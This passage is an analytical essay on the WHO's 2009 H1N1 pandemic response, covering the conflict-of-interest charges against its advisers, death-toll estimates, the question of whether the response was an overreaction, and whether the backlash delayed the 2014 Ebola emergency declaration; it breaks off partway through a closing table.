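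Flynn argued that the right of 800 million Europeans to be informed should outweigh the privacy of a few experts. WHO accepted in the June statement that its decision had fostered suspicion, and it promised to publish the members' names and a summary of their interests when the pandemic ended. It did so that August.

The BMJ article also includes evidence against the idea that a secret group was pushing for a declaration. Representatives of eight countries with widespread outbreaks joined the committee when it discussed whether to declare a pandemic. WHO had invited them so it could hear any reservations from the governments that expected to suffer most from the economic disruption.

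### Advisers paid by drug companies

Most of Cohen and Carter's evidence concerned a different, earlier group of advisers. In October 2002 WHO held a meeting in Geneva to work out how countries should use vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic. Representatives of Roche, which made the antiviral oseltamivir (Tamiflu), and one other drug company attended. WHO published the resulting guidelines in 2004. Three outside experts wrote annexes to them, and all three had ties to companies that could gain from the advice.

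| Author | Subject of the annex | Ties that Cohen and Carter reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fred Hayden | Antiviral drugs | Roche was paying him for lectures and consultancy when he wrote it; GSK, maker of the rival drug zanamivir, had paid him until 2002 |
| Arnold Monto | Vaccines | Consultancy fees and research support from Roche and GSK |
| Karl Nicholson | Pandemic influenza | Travel money and fees from Roche and GSK; he said his financial relations with Roche ended in 2001 |

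Hayden's annex told countries considering antivirals for a pandemic to stockpile them in advance, and many did. All three men said that they had declared their interests to WHO or that WHO required such declarations, and Monto and Nicholson had also disclosed theirs in medical journals. But WHO did not mention these interests in the guidelines, and Chan's office refused to release the declarations. In 2003 WHO had recommended that experts with a conflict of interest not take part in the work it affects. That advice seems hard to reconcile with letting Hayden, whom Roche was paying, write the section on Roche's drug.

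The payments mattered more because experts disagreed about how well the drugs worked. In 1999 expert advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 13 to 4 against approving zanamivir, because it seemed to work no better than a placebo in patients who were also taking remedies such as paracetamol. The agency's managers approved it anyway. Michael Elashoff, a former statistician there, said they wanted something on the market in case of a pandemic. A European regulator told the reporters that oseltamivir's effects were "clear but not very impressive", and that trials had not shown whether it prevented serious complications. In a Roche-funded study, Hayden and colleagues had claimed that the drug cut hospital admissions by 60%, but Cochrane reviewers could not verify the figure.

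The BMJ had shown that WHO concealed relevant interests and that some of the advice was medically debatable, but not that the payments changed the advice. Michael Osterholm, who directed the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, pointed out that 22 scientists and officials had contributed to the guidelines and called it naive to think three of them controlled the result. Osterhaus, whose own expert group on influenza got all its funding from industry, said that excluding everyone with such links would deprive panels of the best specialists.

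Cohen and Carter went further about 2009, asking whether vaccine makers had supporters on the Emergency Committee who pressed WHO to declare a pandemic. They also wrote that the declaration had triggered the vaccine contracts. The science journalist Declan Butler, in *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*, called that claim false. He listed seven countries that had placed large orders weeks before the 11 June declaration, among them Britain, France, Canada and the Netherlands. The United States had ordered $649 million of vaccine antigen, the ingredient that produces immunity, on 22 May. The reporters told Butler he was "absolutely right" when he put these dates to them.

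The dates rule out the simplest version of the conspiracy, in which governments placed no orders until WHO gave the signal. But Butler's conclusion that the committee could not have influenced the orders "in any way" is too strong. The committee had advised Chan to declare an international emergency on 25 April, and governments placed their orders knowing that she had done so. Britain's contracts also depended on the declaration.

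A few weeks after her editorial in the BMJ, Godlee also acknowledged to WHO's review panel that it had overstated what manufacturers made from H1N1 vaccine, but she insisted that the sum was still large.

In her reply to the journal, Chan wrote, "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making." She also said that WHO needed stricter rules for dealing with industry and was introducing them. Two days later, WHO said it regretted not having published a summary of interests with the 2004 guidelines. In December 2009, it had only assured the public that it had "numerous safeguards" in place.

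### "Moderate", but never "mild"

WHO used the word "mild" in its assessment of 11 May 2009 but soon stopped applying it to the pandemic as a whole. On 3 June Fukuda said that WHO hesitated to call the infection mild and that "moderate" was probably fair. Chan was still calling the pandemic moderate in January 2010, even when she described its limited impact as the best health news of the decade. That April the head of WHO's South-East Asia office, Samlee Plianbangchang, agreed with a questioner in New Delhi that WHO had exaggerated the scare. Within hours WHO issued a retraction in his name, saying that talk of exaggeration trivialised more than 17,000 deaths.

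Sandman and Lanard think the evidence that the 2009 pandemic was mild was overwhelming, at least in rich countries. American officials estimated that the virus killed between 8,870 and 18,300 people in the United States in its first year, while seasonal flu had recently killed about 36,000 a year. WHO had long called the 1968 pandemic mild, and it killed about 34,000 Americans out of a smaller population.

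WHO's best counterargument was that many of the people who died in 2009 were young or middle-aged, whereas seasonal flu mostly kills the elderly. One group of researchers therefore counted lost years of life instead of deaths. They found that Americans lost somewhat more years of life in the 2009 pandemic than in the 1968 one, and over three times as many as in a recent bad flu season. Sandman and Lanard accept this as a fair measure, but note that flu experts had shown little interest in it until the death toll turned out to be low.

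WHO also said in its defence that it had always told the public that most patients recover without treatment. That was true but irrelevant, because a pandemic can be terrible even when nearly everyone who catches the virus recovers. Even in 1918, more than 95% of cases were mild in most places in industrialised countries.

The same thing happened at the end of the pandemic. The 2009 guidance included a "post-peak" period for when flu activity has fallen in most countries but another wave is still possible. By early June 2010 Chan was saying that the most intense period had probably passed for many parts of the world, but WHO kept the alert at phase 6. Sandman and Lanard found this incomprehensible, because her words closely matched the definition of post-peak.

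Klaus Stöhr, WHO's former head of pandemic preparedness, thought signs from Australia and New Zealand in July and August 2009 should already have led to a reassessment. WHO had reason to be cautious, because the 1918 pandemic also began with a mild wave. But it could have said that the pandemic had been mild so far and might still get worse.

Some of the alarm came from outside WHO. In the spring of 2009 Fukuda told reporters that a third of the world's population might catch the virus, as in past pandemics, but asked them not to treat two billion infections as a prediction. One headline the next day read "2 Billion Infected? WHO Stokes Swine Flu Fear", though the article included his caveat. A year later Gerd Gigerenzer, a German researcher who studies how people understand risk, complained in the BMJ that the figure had no scientific basis and that WHO had kept it even after the Southern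 Hemisphere's winter brought far fewer infections.

### How a fringe charge became mainstream

Sandman and Lanard call the idea of a fake pandemic absurd, and they set out to explain why so many sensible people came to take it seriously. They think it happened roughly in this order:

1. During the bird flu scare, WHO taught the public that a pandemic is a catastrophe.
2. In 2009 it declared a pandemic, and people could see for themselves that most of those who fell ill got better.
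3. WHO kept calling the pandemic moderate, so it seemed either not to have noticed or not to want to admit what everyone else knew.
4. People looked for a motive, and the advisers' ties to drug companies supplied one.
5. WHO denied the whole accusation, including the parts that were true. When people found that it had changed its web page and concealed its advisers' interests, they had more reason to believe the rest.

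If this is right, people began to worry about conflicts of interest because they had already stopped trusting WHO. The advisers' industry ties were not new, and few outsiders had cared about them before.

Sandman and Lanard also suggest that WHO did not correct itself because organisations dislike admitting uncertainty and fear that changing their message will make them look incompetent. Once they are under attack, any concession feels like surrender. Before the January hearing, the two consultants privately urged senior WHO officials to concede the valid criticisms and contest only the allegation of conspiracy, but the officials contested everything. The story was mostly confined to Europe then. In June, when a leading medical journal made related charges alongside the Assembly, newspapers in North America and India took it up too.

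The explanation fits the sequence of events well, but the evidence for it is thin. Sandman and Lanard cite no polls and rely instead on press coverage, emails from friends and clients, and informal replies from staff in WHO's regional offices, who agreed that the pandemic had been mild. As communication consultants, they may also be inclined to see a communication failure. They disclose that Sandman's clients had included Roche and that the couple owned securities in GSK.

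Their account probably gives too little weight to the money governments had spent. A parliamentarian whose country had paid for millions of unwanted doses had reason to be angry, however well WHO explained itself. WHO might have avoided the charge of lying by calling the pandemic mild in August 2009, but by then governments had placed most of their orders.

### What the Fineberg committee found

Chan proposed an outside review in January 2010, and it began work that April under Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine. Flynn welcomed the choice because Fineberg had co-written a critical study of the 1976 swine flu programme, warning of "group think" among flu experts. Flynn was more worried about the rest of the panel. MacKenzie, whose Emergency Committee was under review, was also a reviewer. Cohen and Carter found that 13 of the panel's 29 members were on the roster from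 which WHO drew its emergency advisers. MacKenzie and another member, Tony Evans, had withdrawn by early July because their work with WHO might make the review seem less than fully independent.

The panel's preliminary report cleared WHO of malfeasance, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic* (2011). The final report, which WHO published later in 2011, reached the same conclusion. The panel interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives, saw internal documents, and found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions. The panel thought critics who assumed a hidden commercial motive had overlooked an obvious alternative, that health officials wanted to prevent deaths.

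The panel had better evidence than Flynn or the BMJ because it could read the Emergency Committee's records and they could not. But an expert who has worked with vaccine makers for years might sincerely overrate vaccines without anyone asking for a favour, and no document would record it. Fineberg seemed to recognise this when he told the BMJ that disclosure is "not enough" for experts whose judgment shapes policy.

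On WHO's conduct the panel agreed with many of the criticisms:

- WHO had no consistent and understandable way of telling the public how severe the pandemic was.
- It had reworded its web pages without notice or explanation, which invited the suspicion that it was quietly changing the definition.
- Its practice of naming advisers only after their work was over did not suit a committee that served for many months.
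- Its procedures for disclosing and managing conflicts of interest were not robust or open enough.
- It had cut back its regular press briefings after declaring phase 6, just when the public needed more explanation.

The panel concluded that the world was poorly prepared for a severe pandemic. It made 15 recommendations, which the World Health Assembly urged member states to support.

### The Assembly's fear of the next pandemic

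In Resolution 1749, the parliamentarians who attacked WHO also said they feared that secrecy would reduce confidence in health advice, which "may prove disastrous" if the next pandemic was much more severe. Flynn said more bluntly in his report that, after bird flu, SARS and H1N1, health authorities had cried wolf so often that people might ignore the next warning and refuse vaccination, endangering themselves and others. He was predicting alarm fatigue, but he cited no survey to show that it had begun.

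He wanted WHO to publish its advisers' names and interests, and expected this to restore trust. But he also wanted the Assembly to encourage governments to "take a more critical stand" on future pandemic warnings. A health minister who followed that advice would question WHO's next warning more closely, but might also act more slowly if the warning was justified.

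## Was the response an overreaction?

Flynn thought the death toll in France, 312 by April 2010, showed how far the authorities had overstated the pandemic. But the death toll only shows how bad the pandemic was, and whether officials acted reasonably depends on what they knew at the time. Expensive preparations can be justified by a real chance of a severe pandemic, even if it turns out to be mild. Still, buying something that will arrive too late to help makes no sense even in a severe pandemic.

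### How many people died?

WHO had recorded 17,919 laboratory-confirmed deaths by 25 April 2010. A death entered this count only if someone took a sample, a laboratory found the virus in it, and the country reported the result. The CDC (2012) pointed out that doctors do not always take samples from people who die with flu, and that the virus may be undetectable by the time of death. Flu can also kill indirectly, by leading to bacterial pneumonia or setting off a heart attack in someone already ill, and the death certificate may then not mention flu.

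Researchers estimate seasonal flu deaths from several years of death records. They work out how many deaths to expect at each time of year without flu, and attribute the excess to flu when the virus is circulating. WHO's figure of 250,000 to 500,000 seasonal flu deaths a year was extrapolated from studies in rich countries. Some critics compared this statistical estimate with a count of pandemic deaths confirmed by positive tests. In its statement for the January 2010 hearing, WHO (2010) called this "comparing apples with oranges".

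Two teams later estimated the worldwide toll. Dawood, Iuliano and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated global mortality associated with the first 12 months of 2009 pandemic*, did not yet have death records for 2009, so they built up their figure from infection rates. CIDRAP News' *CDC estimate of global H1N1 pandemic deaths* (2012) describes how they did it:

1. They estimated what share of each age group fell ill, using data from 12 countries, both rich and poor.
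2. They multiplied this by the share of patients who died, which they knew only for five rich countries. Among adults aged 18 to 64 it ranged from 0.018% to 0.159%.
3. They raised the result for poorer regions, in proportion to how much more often people there die of lung infections.
4. They added deaths from heart and circulatory disease, based on how common these were relative to respiratory deaths in five countries in the Americas.

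*Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013) used actual death records for 2009 from 20 countries with about 35% of the world's population. It measured excess respiratory deaths in each country, then used a statistical model to project the results to the rest of the world, based on indicators such as income, age structure and the number of doctors. WHO paid for the study, and so had an interest in the answer.

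| Estimate | Period | Deaths (range) | Share under 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawood and colleagues, respiratory deaths | First 12 months in each country | 201,200 (105,700–395,600) | About 80% |
| Dawood and colleagues, with heart and circulatory deaths | First 12 months in each country | 284,400 (151,700–575,400) | 80% |
| Simonsen and colleagues, respiratory deaths | April to December 2009 | 123,000–203,000 | 62–85% |
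| Simonsen and colleagues, respiratory deaths from seasonal flu | An average season before 2009 | 210,000 (148,000–249,000) | 19% |

The third row gives a range because the researchers calculated the total in two ways. Using deaths among people of all ages, they got about 189,000. But so few older people died of H1N1 in some European countries that the model could not separate those deaths from others, and it sometimes produced a negative number. So the researchers also scaled up the clearer figures for people under 65, which gave about 138,000.

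The two teams agree fairly well on the total but not on where people died. Dawood and colleagues put the highest death rates in Africa, while Simonsen and colleagues found the highest in the Americas and a much lower rate in South Africa than Dawood's team had projected. Neither team had much data from Africa or South-East Asia, so their agreement on the total is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the true toll was almost certainly many times the confirmed count. Simonsen and colleagues think their own figures are too low because they leave out deaths after December 2009 and deaths recorded under other causes. In Mexico and Argentina, counting deaths from all causes roughly doubled the toll. If that held everywhere, the total for 2009 would be 300,000 to 400,000.

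Even so, H1N1 killed far fewer people than earlier pandemics. The 1968 pandemic killed about a million people when the world's population was roughly half its 2009 size. WHO had told planners to expect 2 to 7.4 million deaths in a future pandemic and called this range relatively conservative. The central estimate for H1N1 by Dawood and colleagues is about a seventh of the low end of that range.

The pandemic was especially mild in Europe. Simonsen and colleagues estimate about 5 respiratory deaths per 100,000 people in Mexico and Argentina, but only 0.3 in Spain, France and Germany. Many of the parliamentarians who accused WHO of exaggeration therefore came from countries that had suffered unusually little.

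### Counting years of life instead of deaths

A death at 85 and a death at 35 count equally in a death toll, which matters here because H1N1 mostly killed younger people. Researchers calculate years of life lost by multiplying the deaths in each age group by the remaining life expectancy at that age.

*Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* (Viboud, Miller and colleagues, 2010) estimates that the pandemic killed between 7,500 and 44,100 Americans from May to December 2009 and took between 334,000 and 1,973,000 years of life. It puts the average age at death at 37, compared with 76 in seasonal flu. The low figures include only deaths that doctors attributed to pneumonia or flu, and the high ones include excess deaths from every cause. Americans lost more years of life than in the 1968 pandemic only if the true figure is near the top of this range. If it is at the bottom,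 they lost fewer than in a typical season of H3N2, the most severe kind of seasonal flu. Viboud and colleagues argued for using the high figure when comparing H1N1 with 1968, because researchers had estimated the 1968 toll in the same way, but they called their assessment tentative.

Even measured by years of life lost, the pandemic looks no worse than ordinary flu in the Netherlands. *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality* (2012) applied one method to both and found 612 deaths in the pandemic, against 1,956 in an average flu season. Each pandemic death meant about 26 lost years of life and each seasonal death about 9, so the totals were close, at 15,845 and 17,908 years. Children under five were an exception, with an estimated 77 deaths from the pandemic, compared with 16 in an average season.

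Dawood and colleagues estimated that the pandemic took 9.7 million years of life worldwide, 3.4 times what the same number of deaths would have taken if the victims had been as old as those of seasonal flu in rich countries. That is about 34 years lost per pandemic death, against 10 per seasonal death. A comparison with a normal flu year must also account for the number of deaths, because seasonal flu probably kills more people in a year than H1N1 did. At 10 years each, WHO's 250,000 to 500,000 seasonal deaths would take 2.5 to 5 million years of life, so the pandemic would have taken two to four times as many as an ordinary year. The difference would be smaller if seasonal flu is deadlier than WHO thought. Paget, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Global mortality associated with seasonal influenza epidemics*, cite a 2017 estimate of 290,000 to 650,000 deaths a year from respiratory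 causes alone.

In its written answers to Flynn, WHO attributed the low death rate mainly to the virus itself, though it gave some credit to intensive care and antiviral drugs. It said that the virus had killed a smaller share of patients than earlier pandemic viruses and that relatively few elderly people had caught it. Defenders of the response could argue that preparations kept the toll low, but this is mostly wrong for the vaccine, which Simonsen and colleagues note came too late to play a role in 2009.

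### When is a false alarm worth it?

Nobody knew in the spring of 2009 how deadly the virus would be. Preparing for an unlikely danger is worth the cost if the probability of harm is above the *action threshold*, which equals the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would prevent.

Suppose preparing costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. If the probability is 5%, not preparing costs 5 on average, so preparing is the better choice even though 95 of every 100 such alarms will be false.

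Someone else who hears the same warning might stand to lose only 10. Preparing still costs 1, so this person's threshold is 10%, and a 5% chance of harm is too low to justify preparing. The average loss from not preparing is 0.5, half the cost of preparing.

| | Stands to lose 100 | Stands to lose 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Action threshold | 1% | 10% |
| Average cost of ignoring a 5% warning | 5 | 0.5 |
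| Cost of preparing for 100 such warnings | 100 | 100 |
| Average cost of ignoring all 100 | 500 | 50 |

In 2009 a pregnant woman had much more to lose from the flu than a healthy man of 70 who still had some immunity from a virus he had caught decades earlier, so it was sensible for her to act on the warning and for him to ignore it. Someone who turned down the vaccine that autumn was therefore not necessarily tired of warnings. A government might still want people at low risk to get vaccinated, because it also considers the infections they would pass on.

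One false alarm is weak evidence about whether a warning was reasonable. The world had a 95% chance of avoiding a severe pandemic if the risk was 5%, and a 99.9% chance if the risk was only 0.1%. These chances are so close that a mild outcome is little help in distinguishing a sound warning from an exaggerated one. Condemning the warning because the pandemic was mild is *outcome bias*, the mistake of judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what was known when it was made.

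The threshold also depends on how well the preparations would work. For example, France's vaccination campaign cost about €700 million. Suppose it would have prevented 10,000 deaths in a severe pandemic, and the government was willing to pay €1 million to prevent each death. With these invented numbers, the campaign is worth its cost if the chance of a severe pandemic is above 7%. If the vaccine comes after the peak and prevents only 2,000 deaths, the threshold rises to 35%. French officials knew by late June that the vaccine would probably come late, so they needed a much stronger reason to order it for nearly everyone.

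Cheaper measures are justified at lower levels of risk. Even a small risk justifies a public warning or closer monitoring of hospitals, because both cost so little. WHO could therefore have been right to raise the alarm even if some governments bought too much vaccine.

### What officials knew when they ordered vaccine

In late April 2009, a 5% chance of a severe pandemic would have been a modest estimate. One of the twentieth century's three flu pandemics had been catastrophic, and Simonsen and colleagues note that early events in Mexico and Argentina suggested a pandemic at least as bad as the one in 1957.

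The news then improved, but not everywhere. Outside Mexico, most patients had a mild illness. Fukuda said in early June that the first cases in Chile and Australia looked much like those in the north, with most cases mild but some patients in respiratory failure, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO drawing closer to declaring a pandemic*. When Chan declared the pandemic on 11 June, she said most severe and fatal infections were in people aged 30 to 50, and a third to half of them had previously been healthy. CIDRAP also quotes her as saying it was "prudent to anticipate a bleaker picture" in poorer countries.

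Governments in the northern hemisphere had to decide whether to order vaccine before they knew how the southern winter would turn out. Vaccine took about five months to arrive, so a country that ordered at the end of August might not have had any until late January. Ordering some vaccine in May or June was therefore reasonable, even for a minister who thought the pandemic would probably be mild. It was harder to justify ordering two doses for nearly every inhabitant without a way to reduce the order later.

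Writing on the website Science-Based Medicine in 2010, Yale University neurologist Steven Novella defended the decision to declare a pandemic. He compared punishing WHO for a false alarm to suing a surgeon whenever a removed appendix turns out to be healthy. Surgeons accept some unnecessary operations because a burst appendix is so dangerous, and patients would be worse off if fear of lawsuits made surgeons wait. The comparison works well for the spring of 2009. But surgeons are supposed to reconsider an operation if a scan is reassuring, and by the end of August health officials had similarly reassuring evidence about the pandemic.

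### Stöhr's criticism and Fukuda's defence

The strongest criticism of the response is that officials did not scale it down when Australia and New Zealand had a mild winter outbreak. Stöhr, who made this case in May 2010, recalled that he and other virologists had thought at the time that the virus was unlikely to become more severe. He also thought WHO had not needed to move to phase 6 so early, though he acknowledged that this was a judgment in hindsight.

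Fukuda had already given WHO's answer at the January hearing, when Flynn asked why WHO had kept its highest alert level after the pandemic turned out much milder than expected. Fukuda replied that health officials sometimes have to make urgent decisions under great uncertainty, and that he preferred a moderate pandemic with ample vaccine to a severe one with too little. Chan had drawn the same comparison between the two kinds of pandemic at a WHO board meeting on 18 January, according to a news summary by KFF, an American health policy organisation. CIDRAP News' *European hearing airs WHO pandemic response, critics' charges* (2010) reports that Fukuda also compared the early response to treating a patient with chest pain, since a doctor does not wait for the pain to become severe.

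Anyone would prefer Fukuda's first situation, because a moderate pandemic is better than a severe one however much vaccine there is. But governments could choose only how much vaccine to have, not how severe the pandemic would be. Fukuda presumably meant that too much vaccine is a smaller mistake than too little. That is a good reason to order early, but it does not explain why a government should keep the whole order once a severe pandemic has become less likely.

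The evidence from the southern hemisphere was more mixed than Stöhr suggested. Argentina had its main wave in the same winter as New Zealand, and its death rate was among the highest that Simonsen and colleagues measured. A mild first wave also did not guarantee a mild second one, as 1918 had shown. In Europe and Asia, most deaths from the 1968 pandemic came a year after the virus first spread. Still, Australia and New Zealand were probably the best guide for western Europe, because they were wealthy, had good hospitals, and had just been through a whole winter with the virus.

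Suppose the southern winter reduced the chance of a severe pandemic from 5% to 2%. In the worked example, someone who stands to lose 100 should still prepare, though the case is weaker, and anyone who stands to lose less than 50 should not. A government in that position would keep enough vaccine for pregnant women, people with chronic illnesses and health workers, and try to cancel some of the doses meant for healthy adults. It might also keep a reserve in case the virus changed.

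How much a government could save depended on its contracts. France could cancel doses for a fraction of their price, so it had good reason to reconsider in September instead of January. Britain could save money only if GSK agreed to renegotiate. Otherwise, it might as well take the vaccine.

At the end of the Southern Hemisphere's winter, WHO could have advised governments to review how much vaccine they still needed. It could not cancel their orders, and its phase system had no lower level for a virus that was still spreading widely.

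Fukuda's comparison also leaves out any harm a false alarm does to the next warning. If people respond less next time, that loss is part of the cost of preparing. In the worked example, a loss of trust worth 3 would raise the cost from 1 to 4 and the threshold from 1% to 4%. A 5% warning would then be only just worth acting on, and a 2% warning would no longer be worth acting on.

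## Did the backlash make WHO slower to warn?

A common claim is that the H1N1 backlash made WHO reluctant to declare later emergencies. This is true only if WHO declared an emergency later than the facts justified, and did so partly because of the backlash.

The reason for WHO's delay is much harder to establish than the delay itself. A reason is *documented* if officials wrote it down at the time, *testified* if someone who took part described it later, and only *inferred* if outsiders worked it out from what WHO did.

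The two main test cases are Ebola in 2014, when Chan was still director-general, and COVID-19 in 2020, under her successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus.

### The Ebola delay

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick or have died, and has killed up to 90% of patients in some outbreaks. On 13 March 2014 Guinea's health ministry asked WHO and the medical charity Doctors Without Borders for help with a mysterious disease, according to *Learning from Ebola Virus*. About a week later a laboratory in Lyon identified it as Ebola, and WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March. Guinea's formal notification followed on 25 March. Limn's *Ebola's Ecologies* puts the count that day at 86 suspected cases and 60 deaths.

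Chan declared an international emergency on 8 August, four and a half months after the announcement. Nearly 1,000 people had died by then, and the death toll passed 10,000 the following March. In 2009 she had declared the H1N1 emergency one week after the United States notified WHO.

Much of what is known about the delay comes from internal emails and memos that the Associated Press obtained and reported on in March 2015. CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* carries the full investigation. In mid-April an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office wrote that the known cases were "the tip of an iceberg" and asked Geneva for half a dozen experienced responders. Another official, Stella Chungong, warned that controlling the outbreak would take a drastic change of course. In public, WHO was much calmer. Gregory Hartl, the spokesman who had admitted in 2010 that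 WHO's old web page was confusing, told reporters in early April that this outbreak was no different from earlier ones. On Twitter he asked whether people wanted to disrupt a country's economic life over 130 suspected and confirmed cases.

Reported cases fell in late April and May, partly because families were hiding their sick, and then rose again. The argument over a declaration began in June:

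- On 4 June Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, told Sylvie Briand, who headed the department for epidemic diseases, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Briand advised against it.
- On 10 June Briand, Fukuda and others sent Chan a memo saying that Ebola might soon reach Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. It also warned that affected countries might see a declaration, or even a meeting of the Emergency Committee, as "a hostile act".
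- On 9 July the CDC activated its own emergency operations centre.
- On 20 July a visibly ill passenger from Liberia landed in Lagos, Nigeria, and infected 19 people there.
- On 30 July Joanne Liu, the international president of Doctors Without Borders, told Chan in Geneva that she had the authority to declare an emergency and needed to use it.

### The reasons in the emails

Officials were mainly afraid of antagonising the affected governments and damaging their economies. Guinea depends on mining for foreign currency, and a WHO expert wrote that its government reported only confirmed cases to reassure foreign mine workers. Officials also worried about the pilgrimage to Mecca that October, because further Saudi travel restrictions would put the government of Guinea, a mostly Muslim country, in political difficulty.

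Briand also made a public health argument, in an email quoted in *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017). She wrote that a declaration obliges WHO to make recommendations, which could hurt the country without helping to control the disease. She called a declaration "a last resort", and later told the Associated Press that for a developing country it was like signing a death warrant.

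Her fear had some basis, since more than 40 countries imposed travel or trade restrictions that WHO had not recommended. Some of these made it harder to get health workers and supplies into the region. But the declaration also brought help. The United States ordered up to 3,000 troops to West Africa, and Britain, France, China and Cuba promised clinics or medical staff.

None of the emails that the Associated Press quotes mentions the criticism over H1N1. This is evidence against the claim, but it isn't strong, because officials may be more willing to tell their director-general that a declaration would hurt Guinea's economy than that it might embarrass her again. The Associated Press also posted only six of the documents, according to CIDRAP. Fukuda, one of the memo's senders, had been accused of a false alarm before and had defended the H1N1 response to the Council of Europe in 2010, but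 we can only guess whether he was thinking of that in June 2014.

WHO denied that politics had delayed the declaration. Its spokeswoman Margaret Harris said people had misread the documents, CTV News reports. According to WHO's internal talking points, people crossed between Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone all the time, so WHO was waiting to see whether Ebola threatened countries outside that area, which it did only when the sick passenger reached Nigeria. Christopher Stokes of Doctors Without Borders thought it very strange not to count an epidemic in three countries as international. The explanation also does not fit the 10 June memo, in which the virus was already expected to reach three more countries.

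When *The New York Times* reported in early 2015 that some of Chan's critics and supporters wondered whether her experience in 2009 had made her "gun-shy", she said it had not. Her denial is some evidence, because she made the decision. But she had an obvious reason to say so, and WHO had also denied political motives that were documented in its own memos.

### Who blames H1N1?

The best evidence for the claim comes from the independent panel that Chan set up in March 2015 under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain. In its final report that July, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) called the delay "significant and unjustifiable" and said that independent and courageous decision-making had been absent in the early months. The report has a box listing about a dozen causes, one of which is that critics had attacked WHO for declaring an emergency over H1N1. The same sentence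 also lists a lack of data and worries about trade and about challenging governments.

The panel had met senior WHO staff, so someone may have told its members that people were thinking about 2009. But the panel did not name a witness, cite a document, or say how much this cause mattered compared with the others. Later accounts are often more definite. The Canadian medical journal CMAJ, in its news story on the panel's report, described WHO as "smarting from criticism" over H1N1 when it held back.

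Academic writers have made similar claims. *Learning from Ebola Virus* mentions past accusations of alarmism against Chan when it describes how calmly WHO headquarters received the first reports. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* argues that WHO had been moving since 2006 from fighting outbreaks to issuing guidelines, that the H1N1 "overreaction" sped this up, and that WHO hesitated over Ebola as a result. In *WHO is responsible for the failure on Ebola?* (Duck of Minerva, 2015), the political scientist Joshua Busby suggests that the damage to WHO's reputation may have made it reluctant to declare an emergency too early, but he admits that this is "somewhat speculative".

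### Money, deference and a familiar disease

WHO had much less money for outbreaks than in 2009. Member states and donors gave less after the financial crisis of 2008, and WHO's outbreak department shrank by about 20% in 2013. For 2014–15, governments halved the budget line for outbreaks and crises. According to CMAJ, staff at the regional office for Africa fell to 10 between 2011 and 2013, though this presumably counts only emergency staff. At the same time, WHO was dealing with polio, several wars, and MERS, a new respiratory disease in the Middle East. On 2 June a WHO scientist warned colleagues that the agency was "overwhelmed with outbreaks".

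These cuts help explain why WHO sent too few experienced people and lost track of the virus. They are a poor explanation for its decision not to declare an emergency, because a declaration costs WHO almost nothing and is meant to bring in money and staff from elsewhere. By June the warnings had reached Briand and Fukuda, who argued against a declaration for other reasons.

The timing of WHO's budget problems mostly points to the financial crisis, rather than to governments cutting its funds because they thought it had wasted money on H1N1. Kamradt-Scott (2015), in *Global Health Security and Its Discontents*, notes that WHO and other United Nations agencies were already losing contributions by 2009, before the Council of Europe began its inquiry. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel traced the problem further back, to governments' long refusal to raise their fixed contributions. It reported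 that WHO's money had lost a third of its purchasing power since 2000.

Kamradt-Scott also notes that WHO listed "global health security" among its top priorities in 2006 but had almost entirely dropped the phrase by 2014 and gone back to drier technical language. The H1N1 affair probably wasn't the main cause, because some governments had objected to the phrase since 2007. Indonesia had stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 virus because companies used them to make vaccines that richer countries had reserved for themselves. When European negotiators tried to put the phrase into an agreement on sharing viruses, Indonesia, India, Brazil and Thailand had it removed. Kamradt-Scott thinks WHO gave way because it feared that governments would impose further controls on it.

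WHO had reasons unrelated to swine flu to avoid offending its members. In 1970 its director-general announced a cholera outbreak that Guinea had not reported, and governments rebuked him. After WHO warned travellers away from places affected by SARS in 2003, governments added a rule that the director-general must consult an Emergency Committee before declaring an emergency. The fear of a "hostile act" fits this history at least as well as it fits a worry about being accused of exaggeration.

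Ebola was also a familiar disease. Honigsbaum, who interviewed people involved in the response, argues that experts had come to see it as a rare and containable illness of remote forests. About two dozen earlier outbreaks had caused only 2,200 infections and 1,500 deaths in total. Pierre Rollin, an Ebola specialist at the CDC, came home from Guinea in May believing that the outbreak would soon end on its own. He did not work for WHO and had no reputation to protect after H1N1, so his mistake suggests that WHO's calm that spring came mostly from ordinary misjudgment. WHO had also sent far more people than usual. About 65 foreign experts were in Guinea by mid-April, whereas WHO had sent an average of two to five to earlier Ebola outbreaks, according to an estimate by Kamradt-Scott that Honigsbaum cites.

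Honigsbaum also links the delay to an internal system for grading emergencies, which he says WHO introduced after the "false alarm" of 2009, partly to make its decisions more transparent. Officials could raise Ebola to grade 2, with "moderate public health consequences", without alarming Guinea's trading partners. This may have made it easier to wait, but the system was separate from the treaty and did not prevent Chan from declaring an emergency. Honigsbaum gives more weight to the treaty's decision chart, under which countries must always report a new type of flu but must report Ebola only if it meets certain tests. But that chart dates from 2005, and Guinea had reported its outbreak by 25 March anyway.

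Abeysinghe gives a related explanation in *Action and Inaction*. WHO's rules and habits favour new diseases that spread fast, so H1N1 immediately looked like an international emergency, whereas Ebola had been known since 1976 and needed close contact to spread. But she acknowledges that the treaty defined an emergency broadly enough for WHO to have declared one over Ebola early on.

In May 2014, weeks before the argument over Ebola, Chan declared an emergency because polio was spreading across borders again, so the backlash had not made WHO reluctant to declare emergencies in general. But declaring one over polio was much safer. WHO had spent decades trying to eradicate the disease and had a cheap vaccine, and nobody was likely to accuse WHO of inventing it.

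The possible reasons for the Ebola delay therefore have very different kinds of support.

| Possible reason | Evidence | When it could have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Experts expected a small outbreak that would soon end | Documented and testified | March to May |
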